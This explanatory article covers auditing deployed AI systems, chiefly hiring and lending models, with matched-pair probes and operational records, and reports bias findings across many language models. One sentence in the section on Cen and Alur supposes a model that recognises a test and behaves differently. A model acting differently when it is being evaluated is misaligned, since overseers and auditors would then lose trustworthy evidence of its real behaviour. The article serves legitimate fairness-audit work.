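# Auditing deployed AI systems with constructed test cases and operational records

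## What it means to audit a working system with constructed cases

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system against criteria set in advance, such as that a hiring tool treats men and women alike or that a lending model gives the same answer to the same application. Auditors can read documents and code, study past decisions, or send the system invented cases, called *probes*, and examine its responses. The *audited system* is the whole service that applicants or users deal with, consisting of the model and its instructions, settings, filters and decision thresholds. The *provider* is the organisation that builds or serves that system, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it to make or support decisions. If a bank buys credit-scoring software from a vendor, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

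Most testing of AI happens before release, on fixed benchmark datasets. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, argue that this leaves out too much. A deployed system often combines several models with data pipelines and human users, and the conditions around it keep changing, so a model's good benchmark score is weak evidence of how well the whole service works for people. They want audits to continue for as long as the system runs.

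### One application, sent four times

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide on car loans. An auditor invents an applicant, Emily Walsh, a nurse with a steady income and a clean credit history, and submits her application, which the system approves. The auditor then submits the same application under the name Lakisha Washington, and the system declines it. The two applications are a *matched pair* because they are identical except for one attribute. If decisions differ across many such pairs, mostly in the same direction, the system shows *bias*, a systematic difference in treatment tied to an attribute that should play no part in the decision. One pair can't establish bias, partly because many AI systems give different answers to the same input.

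Next the auditor sends Emily Walsh's application with "nurse" typed as "nusre", and the system declines it. This is *brittleness*, a tendency to change the answer when the input changes in ways that should not matter. Bias and brittleness can look alike from outside, but bias consistently favours one group over another. If swapping names flips one decision in ten, with half the flips in favour of each group, the system is brittle about names. Individual applicants have good reason to complain, but neither group is worse off overall.

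Three months later the auditor resubmits the original application unchanged, and this time the system declines it. Unless the different result is due to chance variation, the system itself has changed. A *system change* is an alteration to the system, announced or not, such as a new model version, a stricter approval threshold or a reworded instruction.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a system's developers built or tested it on and the cases it now receives. Suppose the bank has started lending in a farming region where incomes arrive once a year. The software is the same as before, but it may now misjudge creditworthy applicants of a kind that was rare in development. This shift is harder to catch because resending Emily Walsh's application produces the same answer as before. To notice the problem, the auditor has to know who is applying now. That information comes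 from the *operational record*, the stored history of the system's real inputs, outputs, versions and outcomes. The two kinds of drift can occur together, since a provider that sees accuracy falling may retrain the model.

### Tests of human decision-makers

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces the method to the 1970s, when the research unit of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a paired test, two people of different race but with matched finances and background separately make the same request to the same agent or landlord and write down what they are told. Researchers later sent pairs of testers to job interviews, where minority testers on average got fewer second interviews and fewer offers.

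Two people never match exactly, though. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan described the problems with sending paired testers to employers. Researchers matched testers on height, dialect and hairstyle and coached them for days, yet an employer could still see differences between them. The testers also knew the study's purpose and might act accordingly. These studies were so expensive that each could include only a few pairs, so one badly matched pair could largely determine the result.

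They avoided this by sending fictitious résumés instead of people. Between July 2001 and May 2002, they answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 résumés. Most employers received two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. In each pair, one résumé was randomly given a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The researchers took the names from Massachusetts birth certificates, then asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were statistically distinctive but which many people did not perceive as Black.

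Résumés with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black-sounding names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. The names were randomly assigned, so they caused the gap. It is visible only across many advertisements, because 83% produced no callbacks, while employers favoured applicants with White-sounding names on 8.4% and those with Black-sounding names on 3.5%. The gap also depended on résumé quality, so an audit that used only weaker résumés would have found a smaller one. Stronger résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding names, an increase that chance could explain.

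Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged several limits of their study. They measured callbacks, not job offers or wages. They used names to signal race, but some employers may not have noticed the names, and people with very distinctive names do not represent all Black Americans. The study also relied on newspaper advertisements, which leave out people who find work through friends.

That experiment measured a labour market, but in 2022 Kline, Rose and Walters used the method to study particular companies in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They applied through the hiring websites of 108 large firms, aiming for 125 entry-level vacancies at each firm, all in different counties. Most vacancies received eight applications, sent in pairs with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. They sent 83,643 applications in all, and after the first wave they used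 software to submit most of them. Employers contacted 25.1% of the white-named applicants and 23.0% of the Black-named applicants within 30 days, and the gap remained 2.1 percentage points after adjustment for other characteristics.

The differences between firms matter more here than the average. The fifth of firms with the worst racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and Kline and colleagues identified 23 firms as discriminating while limiting the expected share of false accusations to 5%. The average gender gap was close to zero only because some firms favoured men and others favoured women, so pooling the firms would have hidden this discrimination.

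### Carrying the test over to algorithms

Sandvig and colleagues proposed using the same approach on online platforms. Their paper opens with the example of SABRE, a reservation system that American Airlines launched in the 1960s and that came to list many carriers' flights. Travel agents noticed that the first result was often an American flight, even when it was longer and more expensive than others. The company's president told Congress that this preferential display was the reason it had built the system, and in 1984 US regulators required operators of such systems to disclose their ranking criteria.

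Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would work well as a general remedy for problems with algorithms, because nobody can tell what a complicated program will do without running it on data. Reddit had published most of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about what one part of it did. Some of them ended up doing a small audit, feeding data into the code and watching the result.

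Besides the *code audit*, Sandvig and colleagues described four other designs. Researchers can ask a platform's users what they see, but they can't control the inputs, and users' memories are unreliable. In a *scraping audit*, a program issues repeated queries and collects the answers, though it is hard to infer a cause without random assignment. A *sock puppet audit* is a software version of paired testing, in which programs pose as users who differ in some chosen attribute. A *crowdsourced audit* replaces the programs with paid or volunteer humans. Sandvig and colleagues preferred the crowdsourced audit, largely for legal reasons. As they read US computer-crime law in 2014, a researcher risked prosecution for having a program act as a user, but probably not for paying a person to do so.

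Applying the method to software changes two things. The early housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords, none of whom mattered much individually. An audit of an algorithm usually examines one company, which may resist. Software also allows much closer matching. An employer who received one résumé under two names would become suspicious, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to send different résumés and rely on random assignment to balance the differences across thousands of them. A scoring system that keeps no memory between cases can receive exact duplicates, which makes matched-pair tests of language models cheap to run.

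Cen and Alur (2024) claim a further advantage in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*: recruiters who know they are being tested can misreport how they would decide, while a model's answers to queries are guaranteed to be faithful to its behaviour in practice. That guarantee fails whenever the provider or the model can recognise a test and treat it differently.

### The gap, the ratio and the four-fifths rule

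Auditors summarise a difference between groups in two ways. The *selection-rate gap* is the difference, in percentage points, between the rates at which two groups receive the favourable decision. The *selection-rate ratio* is one group's rate divided by the most favoured group's rate. Suppose a screening tool advances 120 of 400 men and 66 of 300 women. The rates are 30% and 22%, so the gap is 8 points and the ratio is 22/30, or 0.73.

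The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, set a well-known cut-off for this ratio in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the *four-fifths rule*, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of *adverse impact*, a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group. Four fifths of 30% is 24%, so the tool in the example fails the rule.

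A procedure that fails this test is not necessarily unlawful. The guidelines let an employer defend it by validating it, that is, by producing evidence that it predicts or measures job performance. A difference based on very small numbers may also be discounted. If a firm advances three of ten men and two of ten women, for example, the ratio is 0.67, but advancing one more woman would close the gap. A low ratio may also reflect an unusual applicant pool, brought in by a special recruiting drive, rather than a fault in the procedure. Conversely, a ratio above 0.8 can still amount to adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant.

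The résumé experiments show how much the choice of measure matters. They pool many employers, so the four-fifths rule does not strictly apply to them, but their ratios can still be compared with its 0.8 threshold. Bertrand and Mullainathan's callback rates give a ratio of 0.67, well below the threshold. Those of Kline and colleagues give 0.92, comfortably above it, although their gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Much of the contrast comes from the base rate. Bertrand and Mullainathan's gap of 3.2 points is large when employers call back fewer than one applicant in ten, but with a top rate of 60% the same gap would give a ratio of about 0.95.

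Matched pairs test for what the law calls *disparate treatment*, which means handling people differently because of a protected attribute. The four-fifths rule screens for *disparate impact*, which means that a practice has a worse effect on a protected group, even if it doesn't use the attribute. A hiring tool that ignores names but marks down career breaks could pass every name test and still fail the rule. Kline and colleagues note that it is unclear whether statistics from such tests could win a disparate-treatment case alone, though they could help an agency decide whom to investigate.

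The federal guidelines may not last. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026) describes a June 2026 opinion in which the Justice Department found their disparate-impact framework inconsistent with Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. The federal personnel office then dropped its references to them, effective 31 July. The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines, and the proposal has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) treats the plan as a statement of intent, not a change in law. But in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Burrows, a former EEOC chair, maintains that the Act's own disparate-impact provisions still cover AI hiring tools.

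### What the auditor can see

What an audit can establish depends heavily on what the auditor is allowed to examine. The last column below draws on Vadlamani and colleagues' survey of auditing roles.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What stays hidden | Who typically has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only (*black-box access*) | Send any input and see the output | The developers' reasons; which cases arise in real use | Outside researchers, civil society, users |
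| Records | Study real inputs, decisions and, where someone stored them, outcomes | How the system would have answered a different case | Regulators, the organisation's own staff |
| Source code and development documents | Check design choices and stated procedures | What the finished model does with a given case | Internal teams, sometimes regulators |
| Model internals | Inspect and run the trained model itself | Real use, unless records come too | Mainly internal teams |

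Cen and Alur give reasons not to rank each row of the table above the one before it. The same training data and procedure can produce many different models, which may differ in accuracy and fairness, so an auditor can't determine from either how the finished model behaves. An auditor can find choices worth questioning in the code. Facebook's feed once gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which unintentionally amplified emotional content, and somebody who saw that formula earlier might have asked why. But only access to the trained model yields evidence about the specific system in use, and queries are the weakest form of such access. Cen and Alur therefore treat this black-box access as the minimum for any meaningful audit. They compare it to crash-testing a car without opening the bonnet. Black-box testing exposes few trade secrets, and the same test still works after the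 developer replaces the underlying model. However, it can't show what the developers intended, which matters under much of US law.

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The city's rules call for historical data from real use and permit invented data only when there is too little real data for a statistically significant result. They also forbid the auditor to infer an applicant's missing race or sex. Cen and Alur observe that an employer with plenty of applicants may therefore still need invented cases if few of them state their demographics.

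Invented cases and records suit different questions. An invented case isolates a cause. If the auditor changes only the name, a consistent change in the answers comes from the name. But an invented case doesn't show how many real applicants resemble it. A record shows what happened to real people, in the proportions in which they applied, but those people differ from one another in many ways at once. If a bank's record shows approval rates of 60% for one group and 45% for another, the cause might be the group itself, or income, or a form that one group tends to fill in on a phone with more typing errors. *Replay* combines the two approaches. The auditor takes a stored real case, changes one attribute and runs it through the system again, which gives a controlled comparison on a case somebody really submitted. Replay requires both query access and the right to hold that person's file.

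## Experiments that change one attribute to detect bias

Researchers can run the résumé experiments on a language model almost unchanged, by having it evaluate the same résumé under two names. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) proposed this kind of audit in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* and tried it on applications for teaching jobs in a large public school district. They found moderate race and gender disparities.

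Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the test on a much larger scale. They used a version of the field experiment by Kline and colleagues to audit 14 language models from eight providers, with 24,024 pairs of Black-named and White-named applicants for each model.

### Building the pairs

Gao and colleagues drew 6,007 real entry-level US job postings from a commercial database, in proportions that matched the large firms in the earlier field experiment. Real postings are worth the extra work because a model may treat names differently for different jobs, and an auditor who invents the jobs unintentionally determines which of those differences the audit can detect.

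For each posting, Gao and colleagues built four pairs of applicants. Each profile listed a school, a degree, grades, past employers, job titles and time in each job, all plausible for the posting's region and industry. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in first and last name. The names were drawn at random from the lists of distinctively Black and distinctively White names in the two earlier résumé experiments. After postings with missing fields were dropped, 6,006 remained, which gives the 24,024 pairs.

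To study gender as well, each profile had four versions: a Black man, a Black woman, a White man and a White woman. Each set of four contains two pairs of a man and a woman of the same race, so there were 48,048 gender pairs per model.

The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager, read one posting and one profile, and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone screen. The model saw each profile in a pair separately. Gao and colleagues used the same wording for every model and profile. They also set the *temperature*, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero so that the same input should give the same output. For OpenAI's GPT-5 models, they switched off the hidden reasoning that normally comes before an answer.

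These choices make the comparison clean, but they also make the test less like a working hiring tool. Gao and colleagues sent their probes directly to the models, without an employer's instructions, filters or cut-offs. An audited system might behave differently if it lets the model reason first or gives it a scoring guide. The realism of the materials and the format of the answer can also change the measured gap between groups.

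As the last step before the analysis, a program recorded the first "yes" or "no" in each response as the decision and excluded responses that had neither. An auditor who does this should count the exclusions by group, because a model that more often fails to give a "yes" or "no" on one group's applications could look fair in the remaining answers.

### Why only the disagreements count

A pair can come out in four ways. The model may advance both applicants, reject both, advance only the White-named one or advance only the Black-named one. Call the number of pairs with each result *a*, *d*, *b* and *c*, and the total number of pairs *n*. The White-named applicants' callback rate is (a + b)/n and the Black-named applicants' rate is (a + c)/n. Subtract one from the other and *a* disappears:

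gap = (b − c)/n

Pairs in which both applicants got the same decision add nothing to the gap. Only the *discordant* pairs, where the decisions differ, show its direction.

GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 of its 24,024 pairs, or 5.8%. It advanced only the White-named applicant in 953 of them and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White-sounding names.

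*McNemar's test* asks whether chance could produce a split that lopsided. If names made no difference, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, equally likely to favour either applicant, and about 698 of the 1,396 should go each way. The test statistic measures how far the real split is from an even one:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Subtracting 1 is a small correction for counts being whole numbers. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the statistic is (510 − 1)²/1,396, which is 259,081/1,396, or about 186. When names make no difference, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only one time in twenty. A value of 186 is far larger than chance would plausibly produce.

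Random variation in a model's answers makes a real gap harder to detect without creating a false one. A model that wavers on borderline applicants will produce discordant pairs, but they should fall about equally on both sides. GPT-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, gave different answers in 2,803 pairs, twice as many as GPT-3.5-turbo, but they split 1,382 to 1,421, so the statistic is only 0.5. This looks like brittleness in the sense introduced earlier, since more than one decision in ten changed along with the name and neither group came out clearly ahead. Gao and colleagues scored each profile only once, though, so nobody can tell how many of those answers would have changed on a second run with the same name.

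Pairing also makes the test much more sensitive, because differences in how strong the applicants are and how easy the jobs are to get drop out of the comparison. Google's Gemma-4-31B favoured Black-sounding names by 0.67 points, with 354 discordant pairs in their favour and 193 against. With matched pairs, that gap is nearly seven times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation). If the two groups had been separate people applying for separate jobs, it would have been only about 1.5 times its standard error, and an auditor could not have distinguished it from chance.

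McNemar's test needs a yes-or-no outcome. If the outcome is a score instead, the auditor can test whether the average difference within pairs is zero, usually with a *paired t test*, which divides that average by its standard error. Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026) used this test in *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* to compare letters for fictional applicants to orthopaedic surgery training. They wrote 30 pairs of prompts that differed only in the applicant's name and pronouns, then had software rate the letters on 4 summary measures and 28 categories of words.

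### Repeated postings and repeated tests

McNemar's test assumes that pairs are independent, but Gao and colleagues used each posting in four pairs. If something in a posting makes a model favour one group, the model may favour that group in all four pairs, and the auditor has learned about only one posting. This is called *clustering*, and ignoring it can make a result look more certain than it is.

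Because the four differences for each posting may be related, the researchers analyzed them in two ways. First, they averaged the four and treated the average as a single observation. Second, they used a *cluster bootstrap*, in which they drew 6,006 postings at random from their own sample, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the gap. They did this 2,000 times to see how much the gap varied. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 95% of the recalculated gaps fell between 1.82 and 2.43 points. An interval that treats all 24,024 pairs as independent is the same to two decimal places, so clustering by posting hardly mattered here, but an auditor has to check to know that.

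Each name also appears in many pairs because the names come from fixed lists. The bootstrap resamples only the postings, so the interval shows how the gap might vary with other postings but not how much it would change with another list of names.

Testing many models raises the chance of a false alarm. With a 5% threshold and 14 independent tests, an auditor has about a 51% chance of at least one false alarm even if no model is biased. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each model's p-value must fall below 0.05/14, or about 0.0036. The results for Google's Gemini-2.5-flash and xAI's Grok-4.1-fast were significant at the 5% threshold but not at the corrected one. False alarms also accumulate when an auditor tests one model on many measures. The 32 measures that Mao and colleagues used would produce one or two false alarms on average at the 5% threshold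 if the letters did not differ.

### What the 14 models did

The table gives the results of Gao and colleagues for race. A positive gap favours White-sounding names.

| Model | Share of applicants advanced | Only White-named advanced | Only Black-named advanced | Gap (points) | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | No |
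| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 428 | 467 | −0.16 | No |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | No |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | No |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 | No |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | 786 | 881 | −0.40 | No |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | Yes |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 404 | 571 | −0.70 | Yes |
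| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | 543 | 792 | −1.04 | Yes |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | Yes |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model in the panel from 2023, was also the only one that favoured White-sounding names. Of the 13 models released in 2024 or later, seven favoured Black-sounding names by a margin that remained significant after the correction, and six showed no reliable gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve other models in the gender part of the audit favoured women and two showed no gap.

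Gao and colleagues suggest that later training, which teaches a model how to respond after it has learned from raw text, first pushed models past neutrality and then brought them back towards it. That may be right, but the audit can't show it, because they varied the names, not the training, and had only one model for the "before" comparison. The audit does show that an auditor can't assume which group a model will favour, or that a result for one model will hold for the next. Of Meta's two Llama models, released within months of each other, one has the largest gap in favour of Black-sounding names and the other has no reliable gap.

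The 2.12-point gap is close to the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues measured among human employers, but the match means little because those employers contacted about a quarter of applicants, while GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91%. The selection-rate ratio for GPT-3.5-turbo is about 0.98. The only result in the audit that would fall below the four-fifths line is for gender. Claude 3 Haiku advanced roughly 22% of men and 28% of women, a ratio of about 0.79.

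GPT-oss-120b advanced 13% of applicants in the race comparison and 45% in the gender comparison, although both supposedly used the same prompt and the same kind of profiles. Gao and colleagues don't explain the difference. Something other than the names seems to have changed between the two runs, so this model's results are less reliable than the others until the cause is known.

### An average of zero

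Pooling results across jobs can hide bias in a model, just as pooling across firms hid the gender gaps at individual firms in the experiment by Kline and colleagues. McNemar's test detects only an overall imbalance in the disagreements, so it can miss bias in a model that favours men for some jobs and women for others.

Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 pairs to vacancies for electricians and 1,000 to vacancies for nurses. For the electrician vacancies, 60 disagreements favour the man and 30 favour the woman. For the nurse vacancies, 30 favour the man and 60 favour the woman. Each set gives a statistic of about 9.3, well above the threshold of 3.84. If the auditor pools the two sets, 90 disagreements favour each side, so the gap is zero and the model passes.

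*Automating Inequality?*, a paper by a team at Bocconi University in Milan, reported this pattern in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 16 November 2026. The team studied résumé writing and résumé screening together because the same kind of model may now write an applicant's résumé and then evaluate it for the employer. Elass (2024) had registered the plan two and a half years earlier in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. In its three conditions, the model is told that the job seeker is a woman, that the job seeker is a man, or nothing about gender.

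Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, describes an experiment in which six models, among them GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek 3.2, wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 US occupations, an average of 60 for each occupation and model. The researchers changed only the job seeker's gender, then had models score the résumés and suggest a salary.

On average across all occupations, men and women scored almost the same. But women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold fewer than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where women hold more than 80%. Even a small difference can decide who makes a shortlist, because many applicants near the cut-off have almost the same score. In a simulated hiring round, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to be shortlisted.

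In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, argues that earlier studies contradicted one another because biases in different occupations can cancel out. He says an AI system can look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation, so he wants auditors to check each occupation separately.

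Following that advice makes gaps harder to detect, because with 98 occupations the Bonferroni threshold falls to about 0.0005 and each occupation has only a small share of the probes. Choosing a few groups of occupations in advance, for instance by the share of women who work in them, reduces this problem. The finding also casts some doubt on the null results of Gao and colleagues, who report only overall gaps. GPT-5.4-mini showed no reliable gap for race or gender, which could mean that neither affects its output or that it favours different groups for different jobs.

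The Bocconi team also separated two ways gender could affect a score. When they changed only the stated gender on a résumé, the models scored it differently. The résumés that models wrote for women also put more stress on friendliness and on willingness to help colleagues and take on extra duties, work that seldom leads to promotion. Even after the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a classifier they had trained correctly identified the intended gender from the wording 81% of the time. If an employer hid applicants' names from the screening model, the stated gender would no longer affect the score, but the wording still could.

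Simple fixes did little to make the models fairer. Asking them to be neutral did not noticeably help, and telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, according to Carrasco Farré, who says many companies rely on instructions of this kind. More detail about education and experience narrowed the differences in the writing but did not reduce the bias in the scoring.

Suggested pay differed by gender more consistently than the scores did. When the researchers stated the applicant's gender, the models suggested 1.6% less for women on average, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000. In occupations where the real pay gap is especially wide, the difference could reach $186. When the researchers signalled gender with a name instead, five of the six models still suggested less for women in those occupations, but GPT 5.4 suggested more.

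Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) stresses that the experiments were in English and modelled on the US labour market, and that the team did not follow any real recruitment.

### What changes along with the name

The change of direction for GPT 5.4 points to a difficulty that all these experiments share. An auditor can't change an applicant's gender or race, only a cue that suggests it, such as a name, a pronoun, a stated label or a society listed on the résumé. Each cue also carries other information that a model may react to. A first name, for example, can hint at age, income or education.

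Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, tried to find out how much each cue contributes. They took 2,484 anonymous résumés from a public collection and made twelve versions of each, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The work history, education and skills stayed the same. The versions differed in four ways:

- the name and title, such as "Mrs." or "Mr."
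- the pronouns after the name
- a line about memberships and languages
- descriptive wording, such as "empathetic" for women and "decisive" for men

They also used at least 670 different full names for each group, and put none of them on more than twelve résumés, to guard against a weakness of short name lists.

Five models estimated salaries for all 29,808 versions, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male version, by 0.98% to 2.82%. GPT-4o-mini, in the role of recruiter, estimated $899 more for men.

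The higher pay estimates for men may not be due only to the applicant's stated gender, because the male and female versions also described the applicant differently. Keita and colleagues therefore ran a further test on 300 résumés, varying the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. Swapping feminine wording for masculine wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations they tested. Swapping the name, title and pronouns while keeping the wording the same raised it in only four. Where this second effect was large enough to detect, it accounted for about a third to three fifths of the whole gap.

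Whether the effect of the wording counts as part of the gap depends on what the auditor wants to know. If the question is only whether a model treats Mr. Allen and Mrs. Walker alike, it doesn't count, because Keita and colleagues added the wording themselves. They took the phrases from lists generated by a language model and didn't check with human readers how masculine or feminine the phrases seemed. But if women's résumés do differ in wording from men's, the wording is one way women lose out, and the Bocconi experiment indicates that résumés written by AI do differ.

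The comparisons between racial groups are weaker. Each group had its own line about memberships, so a gap between two groups could come from the activities listed rather than from race. The models also didn't always recognise the racial cue. In a check on 504 versions, four models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions as intended at least 98.5% of the time, but the Native American ones only 48% of the time and the White ones 8%, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. An auditor who skips this check may report that race doesn't affect a model's output when the model simply failed to recognise the racial cue.

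These results also show that the gender a model appears to favour can depend on which output the auditor measures. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini advanced women 1.85 points more often than men. In the salary experiment, the same model gave lower salary figures for women. The prompts and cues differed, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but either one alone would be misleading about which gender the model favours.

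### Tests outside hiring

The right answer is harder to determine in medicine than in hiring. A hiring tool should give the same answer whatever the applicant's name, but a patient's sex or living conditions can be a good reason to treat the same symptoms differently, so different answers to two cases that vary only in such an attribute don't show that either answer is wrong.

In *Sociodemographic Biases in Medical Decision Making by Large Language Models* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Omar and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases, half of them real and half synthetic. Each case came in 32 versions with the same clinical details. One version had no social description, and the other 31 described the patient as, for example, Black, homeless or on a high income. The researchers compared each model's answers with its answer to the version without a social description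 and with the judgement of physicians.

The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as the physicians' baseline warranted. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as having a high income. The comparison with physicians shows that these differences are probably errors, but it also makes this kind of audit much more expensive than a hiring audit.

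A more recent audit had no such standard. In *Decision-Architecture Dependence and Patient-Gender-Conditioned Allocation in Large-Language-Model-Assisted Nursing Allocation* (2026), three models assigned nursing tasks to one of two equally qualified nurses, a man and a woman. For the six tasks that involved intimate care, the researchers also varied the patient's gender. Changing the patient from a woman to a man switched the choice from the female nurse to the male nurse 57 times and never the other way, though these switches come from repeated runs of the same six tasks and are far from independent. The test shows that the models took the patient's gender into account. But many patients would prefer a nurse of their own sex for intimate care, so a hospital would have to decide whether the models should have done this.

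Another average in the same audit can mislead. The models picked the nurse labelled "Candidate A" for the technical and educational tasks in all 288 observations. Male nurses got exactly half of these tasks because the researchers had given men and women that label equally often. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2026), which covers 22 models, takes a related precaution by giving each model every pair of CVs twice, with the names swapped.

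The altered attribute doesn't have to be a person's. An auditor could give a coding model the same task twice, with a different stated purpose each time, and compare how much of the task it completes.

### From a gap to the number of people harmed

A matched-pair audit establishes the altered cue's effect only on the cases the auditor sent. If women in the audit are 4.8 points less likely to make the shortlist, it does not follow that 1,000 actual female applicants would lose 48 places.

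That calculation holds for a company that recruits only for heavily male occupations, uses one of the six models with a similar prompt, and sets its cut-off where the Bocconi team did. For a company that hires mostly nurses, the effect is reversed. For one that hires across the whole labour market, the losses and gains would roughly cancel out overall, though individual women and men would still be affected. The audit can't show which jobs a company fills, how many applicants are close to the cut-off, whether the tool receives names, or how often recruiters overrule it.

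The sum can also be too low, because it leaves out harm that doesn't depend on the altered cue, such as a penalty for career breaks. An estimate of how many people a system has harmed must start from the operational record.

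## Experiments on whether the test cases themselves distort the result

A matched-pair audit can mislead even when the two applications in each pair match perfectly. If the test applications are too plain, a biased model may treat both applicants alike, and the auditor will then clear a system that discriminates in real use. The auditor may also wrongly find discrimination if the question forces the model to choose between two applicants it would otherwise rate as equal. Researchers have demonstrated both errors in hiring tests.

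### Probes too plain to bring out a bias

Earlier researchers had found that telling a model not to discriminate was enough to remove race and gender gaps from simple tests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) reproduced that finding, then made the prompt more like one an employer would write.

The researchers took about 120 real résumés of IT workers and gave each one names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White man or woman. In the plain condition, the prompt told the model to act as a screening agent and answer yes or no. In the realistic condition, the prompt also named the employer and included a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. Some prompts added that only applicants in roughly the top 10% should get an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

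The table gives each model's average over the four instructions, with and without details about Meta. As before, a negative gap favours Black-sounding names.

| Model | Share advanced, plain | Gap, plain (points) | Share advanced, Meta details | Gap, Meta details (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | −1.1 | 68% | −8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | −0.5 | 49% | −8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | −1.1 | 59% | −6.6 |
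| Gemma-2 27B | 95% | −0.5 | 80% | −2.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 93% | −0.5 | 83% | −3.8 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86% | +0.7 | 53% | −10.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% | −1.9 | 40% | −11.6 |

With some single instructions, the gap reached about 15 points. Whenever realistic details produced a bias, it favoured Black over White applicants and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. The gaps stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks left out the text from Meta's careers page about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have explained the direction of the bias. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps in the same direction.

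The share of applicants advanced may be part of the reason. With a plain prompt, the models accepted at least three quarters of applicants, so not many people were close enough to rejection for a name to change the decision. The models that accepted far fewer applicants with Meta's details also developed the largest gaps. But the share advanced can't be the full explanation, because several of the models that Gao and colleagues tested with plain paired résumés and one-word answers advanced about half of their applicants and still had gaps of a point or less. Nobody knows whether those gaps would have grown under a real employer's prompt.

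Letting a model reason before it answered changed the results again. Gemini's race gap fell almost to zero, but it was about 7 points when the prompt also included an instruction to be highly selective. GPT-4o's gap shrank only to about 4 points. An auditor who tested Gemini with reasoning but without the selectivity instruction would have found almost no race gap.

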